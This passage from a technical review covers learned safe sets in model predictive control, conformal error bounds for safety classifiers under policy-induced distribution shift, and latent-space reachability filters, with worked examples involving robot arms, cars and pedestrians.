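A margin that removes every false acceptance does not make the set invariant, because false rejections can still leave the controller without a permitted plan. This happened with the classifier that rejected slow driving. Suppose a network predicts the car's top safe speed correctly except between 5 and 6 m from the wall, where it permits only 4 m/s. The car could stop before the wall from at least 7 m/s there, so this error causes only false rejections.

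A car 6.2 m from the wall and moving at 7 m/s is in the learned set, since the speed limit at that distance is 7.9 m/s. After one 0.1 s step, the car is about 5.5 m from the wall and still moving at 6.5 m/s or more, whatever action it takes. The network rejects every state the car can reach in that step, so no action keeps it in the set.

But the car is in no danger. After a second step of braking, it is 4.9 m from the wall at 6 m/s, below the 7 m/s limit for that distance, and the network accepts it again. The car left the set for one step and then returned, and Lunardi and colleagues base their theory on such excursions.

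### Three ways to use the set

All three controllers plan N steps ahead, but they differ in which predicted state has to lie in the learned set S. B_k(S) is the set of states from which the arm can reach S in exactly k steps without breaking a constraint. Ordinary control invariance means that S ⊆ B_1(S).

**Receding constraint.** This controller requires the predicted state x(r) to lie in S, where r changes from cycle to cycle. It also adds a penalty to the cost if the last state x(N) lies outside S. Each cycle has three steps:

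1. Find the best plan with x(r) in S.
2. If a later predicted state also lies in S, move r to that state.
3. Execute the first action and reduce r by one.

The hard constraint has a solution while r is above zero, because the state that satisfied it in the last plan is now one step closer. It may have no solution if r reaches zero before the planner finds a later state in S.

Lunardi and colleagues rule this out if, for some K ≤ N, the arm can return to S from every state in S after exactly K steps. r eventually falls to N − K, and the arm can then get from x(r) back to S exactly at the end of the plan. Some plan therefore satisfies both requirements, and the optimizer chooses such a plan if the penalty is large enough. The constraint then moves to the end of the plan and the process starts again.

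The classical controller uses a **hard terminal constraint**, which requires x(N) to lie in S. When it finds no plan, it follows the last one and tries again at every step. Suppose that for some k < N, whenever the arm can reach S in k steps, it can also reach S in N steps. After N − k failed attempts, the arm is k steps from S on its old plan, so a full N-step plan exists again. The arm breaks no constraint in the meantime, so the controller is safe even though it is not recursively feasible. However, the arm may follow the old plan without correction for up to N steps.

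The controller with parallel constraints solves N planning problems at once. The first requires x(1) to lie in S, the second requires x(2) to lie in S, and so on. The controller uses the solution that reaches S latest and counts the steps remaining until the arm gets there. Suppose that for some r below N, the arm can reach S from every state in B_r(S) after some number of steps greater than r and at most N. Then, when the count falls to r, at least one problem for a later step has a solution, so the count never falls below r.

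| Controller | Condition on S | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Receding constraint | S ⊆ B_K(S) for some K from 1 to N | recursive feasibility |
| Hard terminal constraint | B_k(S) ⊆ B_N(S) for some k from 0 to N − 1 | no violations |
| Parallel constraints | B_r(S) ⊆ B_{r+1}(S) ∪ … ∪ B_N(S) for some r from 0 to N − 1 | recursive feasibility |

The conditions weaken from top to bottom. All three results assume an exact model, no disturbances and a solver that finds a plan whenever one exists.

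Verifying these conditions for a neural network is as hard as verifying ordinary invariance, but in one case they follow directly from the definitions. If S contains no false acceptances, the arm can come to rest from any state in S within M steps. If the network also accepts every state at rest, the arm is then back in S, so S ⊆ B_M(S). With a horizon of at least M steps, S therefore meets all three conditions, however many moving states the network wrongly rejects. Likewise, the gap in the car's safe set is harmless if the plan is long enough for the car to stop.

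The parallel controller needs a processor for every step of the horizon, but *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) also tests versions with 4, 8 or 16. One processor always checks the step at which the old plan reaches S, since a solution should exist there. In two arrangements, the other processors check either steps spread evenly along the plan or steps close to its end. In 500 simulated runs per controller, both outperformed the receding constraint even with four processors. A third arrangement, which checked the steps that had come closest to satisfying the constraint in the previous cycle, often completed fewer tasks than the receding constraint.

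### The error in the 2024 proof

*Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* introduced the receding constraint, with a proof that relied on a weaker assumption. The arm only had to be able to return to S from every state in S within N steps, and the number of steps could differ from state to state.

Lunardi and colleagues point out that this proof implicitly assumed that x(r) remains the same physical state as the constraint moves forward. But the controller replans in every cycle and may choose a different state. Suppose the horizon is three steps and the plan is in S at step 2, in a state from which the arm can return to S in two steps but not in one. Only one step of the plan is left, so the last state lies outside S. In the next cycle, the constraint applies at step 1, which would leave the two steps needed for that return. But the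 new plan passes through a different state of S at step 1, from which the arm can return in one step but not in two. The last state is then outside S again, and if this continues, r reaches zero.

Requiring the same K for every state closes this gap. The old condition is still useful because it is the parallel controller's condition with r = 0. That controller tries every step of the plan, so it doesn't matter when the arm returns.

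### Stopping when no plan reaches the set

Nobody has verified any of these conditions for the learned set, so Lunardi and colleagues add a procedure that stops the arm. With the hard terminal constraint, it works as follows:

1. When the planner finds no plan, the arm follows the last one, which ends in S.
2. A second processor computes a stopping motion that starts from the end of that plan.
3. If the planner finds a new plan in the meantime, the arm follows it and normal operation resumes.
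4. Otherwise, the arm reaches the end of the old plan, carries out the stopping motion and comes to rest. The planner can then start again from there.

The receding and parallel controllers start this computation when r falls to a chosen value L. From then on, they follow the current plan unless a new one would reach S later than the current one would.

The procedure prevents all violations if the model is exact and three other assumptions hold. First, the arm can stop within M steps from every state in S, so S contains no false acceptances. Second, the computer has enough processors. Third, it finishes computing the stopping motion before the arm needs it, for which it has L + 1 steps. The proof does not require any form of invariance, so false rejections only make the arm stop more often.

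A false acceptance, by contrast, can leave the arm with no stopping motion. Fontanari and colleagues measured how often this procedure failed on a simulated three-joint arm that had to move to within 0.05 rad of a joint limit. With the parallel controller, it failed 91% of the time at α = 2% and still failed 37% at α = 15%, although the share of all runs that ended in a violation fell from 13.4% to 1.8%. The 2% margin probably failed so often because the permitted speed is low near a joint limit, so 2% of it covers almost no error.

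At α = 2%, the procedure failed less often with the receding controller (65%) than with the parallel one. Fontanari and colleagues found that the parallel controller tended to start the procedure when the first joint was closer to its limit. The parallel controller finds plans for longer, so the arm may get further into the region where the network is wrong before the procedure starts.

A larger M gives a larger safe set, but the stopping motion takes longer to compute. In the 2024 tests with the receding constraint, this computation took up to 80 ms, although the controller had only one 5 ms step. Lunardi and colleagues now use M = 45 and a single solver iteration. The computation took 1.7 ms on average and met the 5 ms limit in 99.76% of 423 cases. In their simulations, a single iteration stopped the arm safely as often as a full solution did.

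### Four hundred runs with a simulated arm

The main test simulates a Unitree Z1 arm using four of its six joints. The arm's tip has to reach a target close to a ball and the ground. The network learned from 600,000 boundary states, which took a 32-core computer about ten hours to generate. Each controller started from the same 400 random positions at rest and ran for up to 800 steps of 5 ms. A run failed if a joint exceeded its limits or the tip hit an obstacle.

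Lunardi and colleagues compared their three controllers with three simpler ones. The first has no terminal constraint. The second requires every plan to end at rest, and the third only penalizes plans that end outside S.

Without a terminal constraint, almost 70% of the runs failed at a horizon of 15 steps. The other controllers depended much less on the horizon. At horizons of up to 30 steps, the three new controllers failed less often than the one with the penalty. At a horizon of 45 steps, the receding controller failed in under 2% of runs once α exceeded 30%. This is at most seven failures in 400 runs, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 3.3%, at 95% confidence. The 70% and 2% rates come from different horizons, so the difference between them is not due to the safe set alone.

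The three simpler controllers also had no stopping procedure and did not check each solution before executing it, so part of the new controllers' advantage may come from these additions. The 2024 experiments better isolate the effect of the moving constraint, because the receding and hard terminal controllers both had the stopping procedure. Out of 100 runs with α = 2%, the hard terminal controller failed 22 times and the receding one 5 times. With α = 10%, they failed 9 and 3 times, respectively. However, the simulation gave the receding controller more time to compute its stopping motions than it would have had on a real robot.

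The controller that ends every plan at rest never failed, but it performed worse than the controllers with the learned set. Lunardi and colleagues compared each controller's cost, which penalizes distance from the target and effort, with the best cost they could find for the whole run. Ending every plan at rest always led to a cost more than 30% above that best cost. The controllers with the learned set were about 15% above it with small margins and 18% with large ones, because a larger margin makes the arm stop more often, usually far from the target. These averages cover only the starting positions from which no controller failed, so they leave out the hardest ones.

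The learned set thus allows the arm to move faster, but with occasional violations. Based on these results, the slower controller that ends every plan at rest is the better choice for a task where even one collision is unacceptable.

Each controller must also finish its computation within the 5 ms time step. The receding controller took at most 4.78 ms in 99% of its cycles. Lunardi and colleagues solved the parallel controller's problems one after another and did not report its computation times. They expect each problem to take about as long as one for the hard terminal controller, which took 4.15 ms.

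### When the arm is heavier than the model

To test the controllers with a wrong model, Lunardi and colleagues randomly changed the masses and other inertial properties of the simulated arm, while the planner kept the original values. The arm now used five joints and had to reach a target without hitting the ground or a window-shaped obstacle. The controllers used a horizon of 25 steps and α = 20%.

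This task required a new network, trained on 1.2 million boundary states that took about 72 hours to generate. The extra joint and more complex obstacles increased the computing time about sevenfold.

None of the controllers accounts for model errors, so they need extra room around the obstacles and joint limits. Adding this room in the planner would have required a new network for every setting. The researchers instead made the constraints in the simulation looser than those the planner used. In one series, they extended each joint's range by 0.4% at both ends and shrank the obstacles by 1.5 mm.

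Failures became more common as the model error grew. The controller that ends every plan at rest was the most robust, followed by the receding and parallel controllers, and the controller without a terminal constraint did worst. With inertial errors of up to 10% and a small allowance, the receding and parallel controllers had about 10% fewer failures than the controller without a terminal constraint and those with only a terminal constraint. Larger allowances reduced failures for all the controllers.

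These tests show how quickly safety degrades, but a designer can't use them to determine how large an allowance a real arm needs, because the researchers chose the allowances by hand and started every run in a series from the same position. Fontanari and colleagues suggest future work on a tube around the predicted path, which would replace the hand-picked allowance with a calculated one.

### How nearly invariant the set is

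Lunardi and colleagues also measured how often their learned sets violate each condition. They took 100,000 states close to the boundary of each set, where violations are most likely, and ran a solver to look for a path that meets the condition. The table gives the share of states for which the solver found none.

| Condition | Set for four joints | Set for five joints |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invariance | 0.91% | 0.72% |
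| Return after the same number of steps K (receding) | 0.69% | 0.56% |
| Return within N steps (the 2024 condition) | 0.62% | 0.52% |
| Hard terminal controller's condition | 0.031% | 0.079% |
| Parallel controller's condition | 0.02% | 0.071% |

Failures fall by a factor of 45 for the first set and about 10 for the second. Lunardi and colleagues think this is why their controllers work better in practice. But most of the decrease occurs between the third and fourth rows, and the receding controller, which was among the safest in the simulations, needs the condition in the second row. So its success must also have other causes, such as the stopping procedure.

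The 0.62% of states in the third row may include false acceptances. For these states, the solver found no way back to the set in any number of steps from 2 to 45. If the arm could have stopped within 45 steps, it would have ended at rest, in a state that the network should accept. So either the solver missed a solution, or the arm could not stop in time and the network had wrongly accepted the state. The second possibility would violate the main assumption of the stopping procedure.

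The weakest condition is also easier to pass because the test allowed a different r for each state, while the theorem needs one r for the whole set. This makes little difference for the four-joint set, since a fixed value of 7 already reduced the hard terminal controller's failures to 0.031%. The test's coverage of earlier states is a more serious concern. The theorem applies to every state from which the arm can reach S in r steps. Lunardi and colleagues describe the condition as being able to move back r steps and then forward to S. If the solver searched for only one such path per sample, it checked less than the theorem requires.

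These percentages are not probabilities of failure, because a planner does not visit boundary states at random. The theorems also require that no state violates the condition.

### From the proofs to the physical arm

To plan within a few milliseconds, the program runs only one iteration of its solver per cycle, so a plan may not satisfy all its constraints. The three new controllers therefore check each new plan against the joint limits and obstacles, and use the previous plan if the new one fails. If a plan requires too much torque, the program reduces the torque and recalculates the motion.

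The program does not check whether the plan reaches the learned set. When the researchers required this exactly, the arm made many unnecessary stops. In one plotted run, the state x(r) is slightly outside the set at several moments, although the proof for the receding controller requires it to be inside. A large α may compensate for such small violations, but the proof does not cover them.

The hardware experiment departs further from the theory. All six joints of a real Z1 arm moved, and its tip followed a box that a person held and moved towards the obstacles. The network covered only five joints, so the wrist also had to be at rest in a fixed position in the constrained states. The planned distance of 15 cm between the tip and the box appeared only in the cost function, and the person was not one of the obstacles in the safe set, so the proofs don't cover the arm's distance to the person.

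The arm's joints have so much friction that planning from measured positions would have worked poorly. Each new plan started from the state that the previous plan had predicted. The arm's built-in controller tried to follow the plan, but the planner did not account for the arm falling behind. The certification method of Wabersich and colleagues also plans from a predicted state but, unlike the Z1 experiment, uses a tube to allow for the difference between that state and the real one.

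The values plotted for joint limits, obstacles and the learned set all stayed within safe bounds. The solver finished within 8.3 ms in 99% of cycles, but the complete program met its 10 ms deadline in only 92%. Lunardi and colleagues expect a faster programming language to fix this. The experiment shows that the receding controller can run on a real arm, but it does not measure how often the controller fails.

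### A verified set for a learned model

Some methods do verify invariance. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, reverse the division of labour. They learn the dynamics with a neural network and then calculate a set that is exactly invariant for that network. Their method covers the allowed states with boxes, each of which gives a range for every state variable, and then removes boxes:

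1. For each box, look for a single action that takes every state in the box into the current collection of boxes.
2. Split the boxes that fail and test the parts again, down to a minimum size.
3. Discard the smallest boxes that still fail.
4. Repeat with the remaining boxes until a round discards nothing.

The process must end because there are only finitely many boxes of the minimum size. Every remaining box then has an action that keeps the system inside the collection, so the collection is control-invariant.

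To test a box, the program calculates lower and upper bounds on the next state. For example, if the car is 6.0 to 6.5 m from the wall and moving at 4.0 to 4.5 m/s, one step of full braking leaves it 5.575 to 6.125 m away at 3.5 to 4.0 m/s. This whole range has to lie in the collection. For a neural network, the program passes such bounds through each layer in turn. The action is unknown at this stage, so an optimizer searches for it while tracking whether each neuron's input is negative, positive or possibly either.

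These bounds may be wider than necessary, but they never leave out a possible next state, so the test never accepts a bad box, though it may reject a good one. False rejections don't destroy invariance here, unlike in the learned set with a gap. If the method discarded the states between 5 and 6 m from the wall, the next round would also discard the state at 6.2 m and 7 m/s, because the car can't avoid entering that range from there. The set may shrink a lot, or even to nothing, but whatever remains is invariant.

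Li and colleagues use the set as a constraint in a predictive controller for a simulated car that has to stay in its lane. The controller is recursively feasible, and the actions stored with the boxes can serve as a backup.

The method needs much more computation as the number of state variables grows. If the smallest boxes divide each variable into 100 intervals, two variables give 10,000 boxes, while the eight variables of the four-joint arm give 10^16. Splitting boxes only where necessary avoids many of these, but the boundary of the set still needs small ones. Lunardi and colleagues can train a network for this arm in hours because they skip verification.

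The guarantee also applies only to the neural network that models the car. If the real car turns a little less sharply than the network predicts, it can leave the verified set in a single step.

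## Using held-out data to bound a classifier's errors

Recordings of a real car can reveal errors that a proof about a learned model of the car cannot, provided the model was not trained on them. Split conformal prediction uses such held-out data to bound how often a prediction or a classifier will be wrong. It works for any model, including a neural network that nobody can analyse, and assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed. But the bound holds only if new cases resemble the held-out ones, and a planner tends to break this condition.

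### From 99 held-out cases to a threshold

Each held-out case gets a score that is higher the worse the prediction was. If a model predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, the score can be the distance between the predicted and the actual position. For N cases and a permitted error level α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 cases and a 5% error level, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 m, the planner keeps the car an extra 0.8 m away from the predicted position.

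The guarantee assumes that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their 100 scores is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest old score only if it has one of the top five ranks, so the error exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 5%. With fewer than 19 cases, k is larger than N, and no finite threshold gives a 5% level.

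We can use the same argument to limit a safety classifier's false acceptances. Suppose the classifier assigns a score to each of 99 held-out unsafe states, with higher scores meaning safer. If the planner accepts only states that score above the 95th smallest of these scores, a new unsafe state drawn in the same way has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

### What the 5% averages over

The 5% is an average over the new case and over the draw of the 99 held-out cases. An engineer calibrates once, so the true error rate depends on which cases are in the set. This rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − k and k. With 99 cases, about 44% of calibration sets give a true error rate above 5%, and about 2.5% give one above 10%. With 9,999 cases, the rate would rarely differ from 5% by more than half a percentage point.

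The guarantee also averages over states. Suppose that 90% of the warehouse robot's held-out states lie in open aisles, where the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, and 10% lie near the corners of shelves, where it is wrong 41% of the time. The overall error rate is the 5% guaranteed, but this greatly understates the error rate near corners. Calibrating the corners separately would give a guarantee for corners as a group, but would require collecting enough cases there. No finite amount of data gives a useful guarantee for every individual state without further assumptions.

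### How the planner changes its own test

If a new planner takes shortcuts past corners and so spends half its time near them, the same classifier in the same warehouse is wrong 21% of the time. This is a policy-induced distribution shift. The controller determines which states the system visits, so data recorded under one controller do not represent the states visited under another.

Data recorded under the new planner change the threshold, which changes the planner again, so the data no longer come from the planner in use. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem. In their example, a car plans around a pedestrian with a certain safety radius, the pedestrian reacts to the car's driving, and the radius no longer fits the pedestrian's behavior. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved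 My Distribution?*, calls the same effect endogenous distribution shift and gives conditions under which repeated recalibration converges. The effect also applies to control barrier functions. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a conformal bound on model error loses its guarantee once a controller uses it, because the controller then produces different trajectories.

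According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some of the proposed remedies keep their guarantee after every change of policy, others show only that the process converges, and others limit only the long-run average of errors.

Replanning also makes exchangeability harder to justify because successive states in a run resemble each other. Taking 100 states from each of 99 runs therefore does not give 9,900 exchangeable cases. For example, if the floor was wet during one run, it affected all 100 states from that run.

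### One prediction or a whole run

A limit on the error of one prediction is a poor guide to the risk of a whole task, because the risks add up over the steps, as they do for the warehouse robot. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead treat a whole run as one case and score it by its largest prediction error at any step. With 99 recorded runs, the 95th smallest of these scores is the radius of a tube that contains the pedestrian's entire path with 95% probability. If the car's plan stays clear of the tube and the pedestrian ignores the car, the task-level risk is at most 5%.

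For pedestrians who react to the car, the method works in episodes. It starts with a radius large enough to make the first plan safe, such as 2 m. The car carries out this plan many times, and the recorded paths give a new, usually smaller radius. Before the car changes its plan, the method adds to this radius a bound on how far the pedestrian's path could shift in response. The bound is β times the largest change in any action, where β follows from assumed limits on how strongly the pedestrian and the car respond to each other. For example, if the recorded radius is 1.2 m, β is 0.5 m for each m/s², and the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s², the new plan must be safe with a radius of 1.4 m.

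This keeps the risk below the limit in every episode, with confidence 1 − δ in the calibration data. To obtain that confidence, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues reduce the permitted error level by √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where n is the number of runs. At a 5% risk and 95% confidence, the car must repeat each plan about 600 times before the reduction falls below the full 5%. The car also follows a fixed sequence of actions during a run, so the method lacks the feedback that defines MPC.

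*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that still replans as it runs. The controller relies on a neural network to estimate the machine's state from camera images, and a monitor raises an alarm when the network seems unreliable. At every step, the planner also maintains a fallback plan that works without the camera and ends in a known recovery set. For example, a delivery drone always has a plan for landing off the road.

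If the monitor sounds the alarm no later than the first serious camera error, the whole run is safe, because the machine follows the fallback from then on. Only one moment per run therefore matters, and Sinha and colleagues calibrate the monitor on the first serious error of each recorded run. These moments are independent from run to run, however closely the steps within a run depend on each other. The theorem states that

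```
P[ no violation during the run ] ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(m + 1) − TV
```

where δ is the chosen error level, m the number of recorded camera failures, and TV the total-variation distance between the recorded first failures and those in later use. With 99 recorded failures, δ = 4% and no shift, the task-level risk is at most 5%.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can bound the TV term tightly without further assumptions. The term is zero if the environment stays the same and the same controller collected the data, using a perfect monitor to trigger the fallback. The proof also assumes that disturbances are bounded and that the first plan has a fallback. In a flight simulator, the method needed far fewer samples to certify an aircraft taxiing in unfamiliar conditions than it would take to retrain the camera network.

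### SODA-MPC: a fallback for unfamiliar pedestrians

*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) uses conformal prediction to decide when a controller should stop relying on its predictions. The controller, SODA-MPC, drives a simulated car past a pedestrian at a crossing. Ten small neural networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the last 14. The conformal score is the variance of the ten predictions in the direction where they differ most.

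While the networks' disagreement stays below a threshold, the car plans around their average prediction. Above the threshold, the car ignores the networks and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at a top speed of 4.5 m/s. This fallback is very cautious, because a pedestrian at the kerb could be anywhere across the 7.2 m road within 1.6 seconds.

The threshold is the 97th smallest of 100 held-out scores, which gives an error level of 1 − 97/101, or about 4%. Contreras and colleagues take only one step from each of 100 recorded trajectories so that the calibration cases are independent. But they train the networks on the other steps of the same trajectories. A neighbouring training input shares 13 of its 14 positions with the held-out one, so the networks' outputs probably differ less on the calibration cases than they would on a new pedestrian. The threshold may therefore be too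 low, which would cause more false alarms than the theory predicts.

By the theorem, if a pedestrian behaves like the recorded ones, the disagreement among the ten networks at a given step stays below the threshold with a probability of at least about 96%. The theorem assumes that pedestrians' behaviour does not depend on the car. In safety-classifier terms, it limits false rejections. It does not limit how often the detector mistakes unfamiliar behaviour for familiar behaviour, or how wrong the average prediction can be when the networks agree, and those are the errors that cause collisions. Calibrating the detector against missed alarms would require recordings of unfamiliar behaviour, just as Sinha and colleagues need recordings of camera failures.

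SODA-MPC also does not check, while it relies on the networks, that the cautious fallback planner could find a solution if it had to take over. The car could therefore be too close to a pedestrian when the alarm goes off. Sinha's controller avoids this by planning the fallback at every step.

The experiments used ten test pedestrians, each in two versions. In one, the pedestrian crosses as recorded. In the other, which Contreras and colleagues call insurance fraud, the pedestrian walks normally for 1.3 seconds and then runs at the car.

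SODA-MPC had no collisions in either version, and it got past 60% of the ordinary pedestrians. A car that always trusted the networks got past 70% but hit pedestrians who ran at it. A car that always used the cautious planner had no collisions but never reached its goal. Another baseline added a conformal margin around each predicted position, but it also failed to avoid pedestrians who ran at the car, because the margin was based on pedestrians who didn't. Ten attacks without a collision are weak evidence, because the true collision rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

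The detector raised 12 false alarms in 270 checks of ordinary behaviour, or 4.4%, close to the intended 4%. It missed the attack in 20 of 230 checks. All 20 misses occurred in the first two checks after the pedestrian turned towards the car. The controller checks and replans only every five steps, so it took about half a second to detect the attack, and the pedestrian could run more than 2 m in that time.

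Contreras and colleagues also tested the detector on recorded street scenes with a larger prediction model, Trajectron++. They again set the error level to about 4% per step, but counted a trajectory as a false alarm if any of its steps exceeded the threshold. This happened in 13.9% of 6,230 ordinary trajectories. The recorded car did not respond to the detector, so a policy-induced shift did not contribute to this rate.

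### Separate error bounds for separate regions

Real pedestrians respond to cars. *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that takes this into account. The controller's neural network receives the car's planned actions and the current positions, so it can predict a different path for the pedestrian under each plan.

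A new policy leads to inputs that differ from the recorded ones, but Wang and colleagues assume that the same input always produces the same distribution of prediction errors. They also assume that this distribution changes gradually across inputs. For two inputs x and x′ in the same region, the total-variation distance between the error distributions is at most L‖x − x′‖, for some constant L.

They then divide the inputs into regions and calibrate each one separately. Within a region of diameter Δ, any two inputs are at most Δ apart. However the new policy redistributes its visits inside the region, the distribution of errors therefore shifts by at most LΔ. A higher quantile compensates for the shift:

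```
error bound for a region = quantile of its recorded errors
                           at level 1 − γ + LΔ
```

Under the theorem, the prediction error stays within this bound with probability at least 1 − γ for each region and each predicted step. With γ = 15% and LΔ = 10%, the bound is the 95% quantile. If LΔ reaches 15%, the regions are too large for the theorem to apply. Halving their diameter halves LΔ, but with ten input variables it also multiplies the number of regions by about a thousand.

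The designer has to supply a value for L, which Wang and colleagues suggest estimating from data or from physical limits. They concede that L can be very large where a pedestrian switches abruptly from yielding to crossing. They also suggest cutting the calibration cases from long recordings with a sliding window. Overlapping windows are not exchangeable, so 200,000 of them may contain much less information than 200,000 independent windows would.

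The error bound depends on the plan, because the plan determines the region, and the plan depends on the error bound. The controller resolves this by alternating between the two:

1. Start from a cautious plan and look up the error bounds for its region.
2. Improve the plan while keeping these bounds fixed.
3. Look up the bounds for the improved plan. If it violates them, return the previous plan.
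4. If the new bounds are at least as large as the old ones and the plan still satisfies them, return it.
5. Otherwise repeat, until the improvement becomes too small to matter.

Each returned plan satisfies the bounds for its own region if the first plan did. But the problem has no terminal set, so a permitted plan may not exist at the next step.

In the simulations, a car crosses a 50 m stretch of road with one, five or nine pedestrians and has to stay at least 2 m away from each of them. The pedestrians' behaviour comes from a model that other researchers validated on real data. The table shows the results for the simpler of two car models. The baseline uses adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its bounds after observing errors.

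| Pedestrians | Success, region-wise bounds | Success, adaptive bounds | Average speed, region-wise | Average speed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 12.5 m/s | 9.6 m/s |
| 5 | 99.5% | 92.5% | 8.4 m/s | 7.0 m/s |
| 9 | 100% | 93.5% | 7.4 m/s | 6.4 m/s |

With the other car model, which includes wind resistance, both methods succeeded in every run, and the region-wise controller was again faster. If each percentage covers the 200 runs that Wang and colleagues report, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

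These success rates are far better than the theorem guarantees. Both methods used γ = 15%, and a car that failed at 15% of its steps would almost never complete 40 steps without failing. A pedestrian who leaves the predicted region usually doesn't step in front of the car, so most prediction errors are harmless. The car is also easy to control, because it sets its speed directly and has no stopping distance. Computing a plan took 99 to 117 ms on average, about as long as the 100 ms between actions.

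Two further experiments isolate the effect of the shift. With L = 0, which is ordinary conformal prediction, about 3.5% of runs ended in a collision. Raising L reduced this to 0.3%. A larger L always increases the safety margin, though, so the improvement doesn't show that the chosen L was correct.

Wang and colleagues also made the regions larger, which grouped recordings at 14 to 15 m/s, where predictions are poor, with the more numerous recordings at 7 to 8 m/s. The error bound at high speed shrank, and collisions increased. The same thing happens to the warehouse robot when a low average error hides larger errors at the corners.

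### Accepting an AI model's output only if its risk is low

*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) applies a chance constraint to the outputs of any AI model, from a robot's movements to a chatbot's replies. The model generates several candidate outputs, and a safety classifier labels each one safe or unsafe. The system discards candidates whose probability of breaking a constraint exceeds a limit, then picks the best one left. If none remains, it uses a default action that the designer assumes to be safe, such as declining to answer.

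To turn a label into a probability, the system runs the classifier on a collection of cases whose true labels are known, which Kim and colleagues call internal test data. Let m be the share of unsafe test cases that the classifier accepts, a the share of safe ones that it accepts, and p the share of candidates that are unsafe before the classifier sees them. By Bayes' rule,

```
P[ unsafe | accepted ] = m·p / ( m·p + a·(1 − p) )
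```

If a classifier accepts m = 0.2% of unsafe candidates and a = 90% of safe ones, and p = 10% of candidates are unsafe, an accepted candidate has a 0.025% probability of being unsafe. The user has to supply p. If a search for high-scoring outputs raised p to 90%, the risk with the same classifier would be 2%, about 80 times as high.

Kim and colleagues also train the classifier on the test data, so the measured error rates would normally be too low. They correct for this with conservative testing, which assumes that similar inputs get similar classifier scores and that the test data cover the input space densely enough. Under these assumptions, every new input has a score within a margin ξ of some nearby test case's score. In the error rate's numerator, they count an unsafe test case as accepted if any score within ξ of its own would be accepted. In the denominator, they count a test case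 as accepted only if every score within ξ of its own would be accepted.

Suppose this raises the accepted share of unsafe cases to 0.6% in the numerator and lowers it to 0.05% in the denominator, while the accepted share of safe cases falls to 85%. The estimated risk rises from 0.025% to 0.08%. The candidate would still meet a limit of 0.1%, but would no longer meet a limit of 0.05%.

Kim and colleagues prove, under conditions they describe as mild, that any output that passes the conservative test also satisfies the original chance constraint. The guarantee depends on the value of p, the smoothness of the classifier and the coverage of the test data. They show that coverage becomes arbitrarily good as the data grow, but the amount needed can be enormous. Under their scaling law, the number of test cases needed to keep both kinds of classifier error below α is at most a constant times α^(−2n),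 where n is the number of input variables. With ten input variables, halving α raises this bound by a factor of about a million.

Kim and colleagues tested their classifier in Safety Gym, which Liu and colleagues also used. They counted entering a hazard zone as a collision and labeled an action unsafe if it led to a collision within the next 60 actions, so the classifier learned about irrecoverable states as well as collisions. With very strict limits, the robot collided 3 times in 10 million actions. A robot using PPO-Lag, a standard learning algorithm that penalizes collisions, collided 1,000 to 3,000 times and earned a similar reward.

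This low rate required a lot of unsafe experience beforehand. The test data included five million unsafe cases from simulation. If at most the 60 actions before each collision are labeled unsafe, collecting that many cases takes more than 80,000 collisions, too many for any physical robot.

In another experiment, a small language model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and the classifier screened them. The share of harmful replies stayed below the chosen limits. The system did better than the language model alone, but only about as well as the best simple method of discarding replies that a classifier rejects. The true labels came from another neural network that rates harmfulness, so the experiment measures agreement with that network rather than with people.

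Choosing one reply to a separate prompt is easier than repeated control because the choice doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so the test cases can remain representative. In Safety Gym, each action changes what the robot observes next. The test data came from earlier policies, while the final robot follows a new policy that also brakes whenever no action passes. The labels also depend on the policy, because whether an action leads to a collision within 60 steps depends on the actions taken in the other 59. The low collision rate is good evidence that the method can work in repeated control, but the limit applies to single actions. A risk of 0.01% per action, the limit Kim and colleagues used in training, would allow a 9.5% risk over an episode of 1,000 actions.

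## Safety filters in the latent space of a world model

Kim and colleagues labelled an action unsafe if a collision followed within 60 actions, so each label depended on what the robot did next. A latent safety filter instead treats an action as unsafe if no later behaviour could prevent a failure. The filter learns to recognize such actions inside a world model, a set of neural networks that compress camera images into latent states and predict how actions change those states. LS3's encoder and dynamics model form such a model.

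### The reachability recursion

A classifier gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the state is allowed and negative if it is a failure. A second network estimates the value V(z), the smallest margin the robot will meet from z onwards if it acts as well as possible. With f(z, a) for the predicted next state, the value satisfies

```
V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }
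```

If V(z) is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure. For the car that brakes at 5 m/s², let ℓ be the distance d to the wall, counted as negative beyond it. V is then the car's barrier function, d − v²/10. At full speed, V is 2 m when the wall is 12 m away and −2 m when the wall is 8 m away.

Engineers call this Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. They can solve the recursion on a grid when the state has only a few variables. *LS3* has 32 latent variables and other world models have hundreds, so *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* uses reinforcement learning on rollouts imagined by the world model. Training needs a discount γ below 1 to converge:

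```
V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }
```

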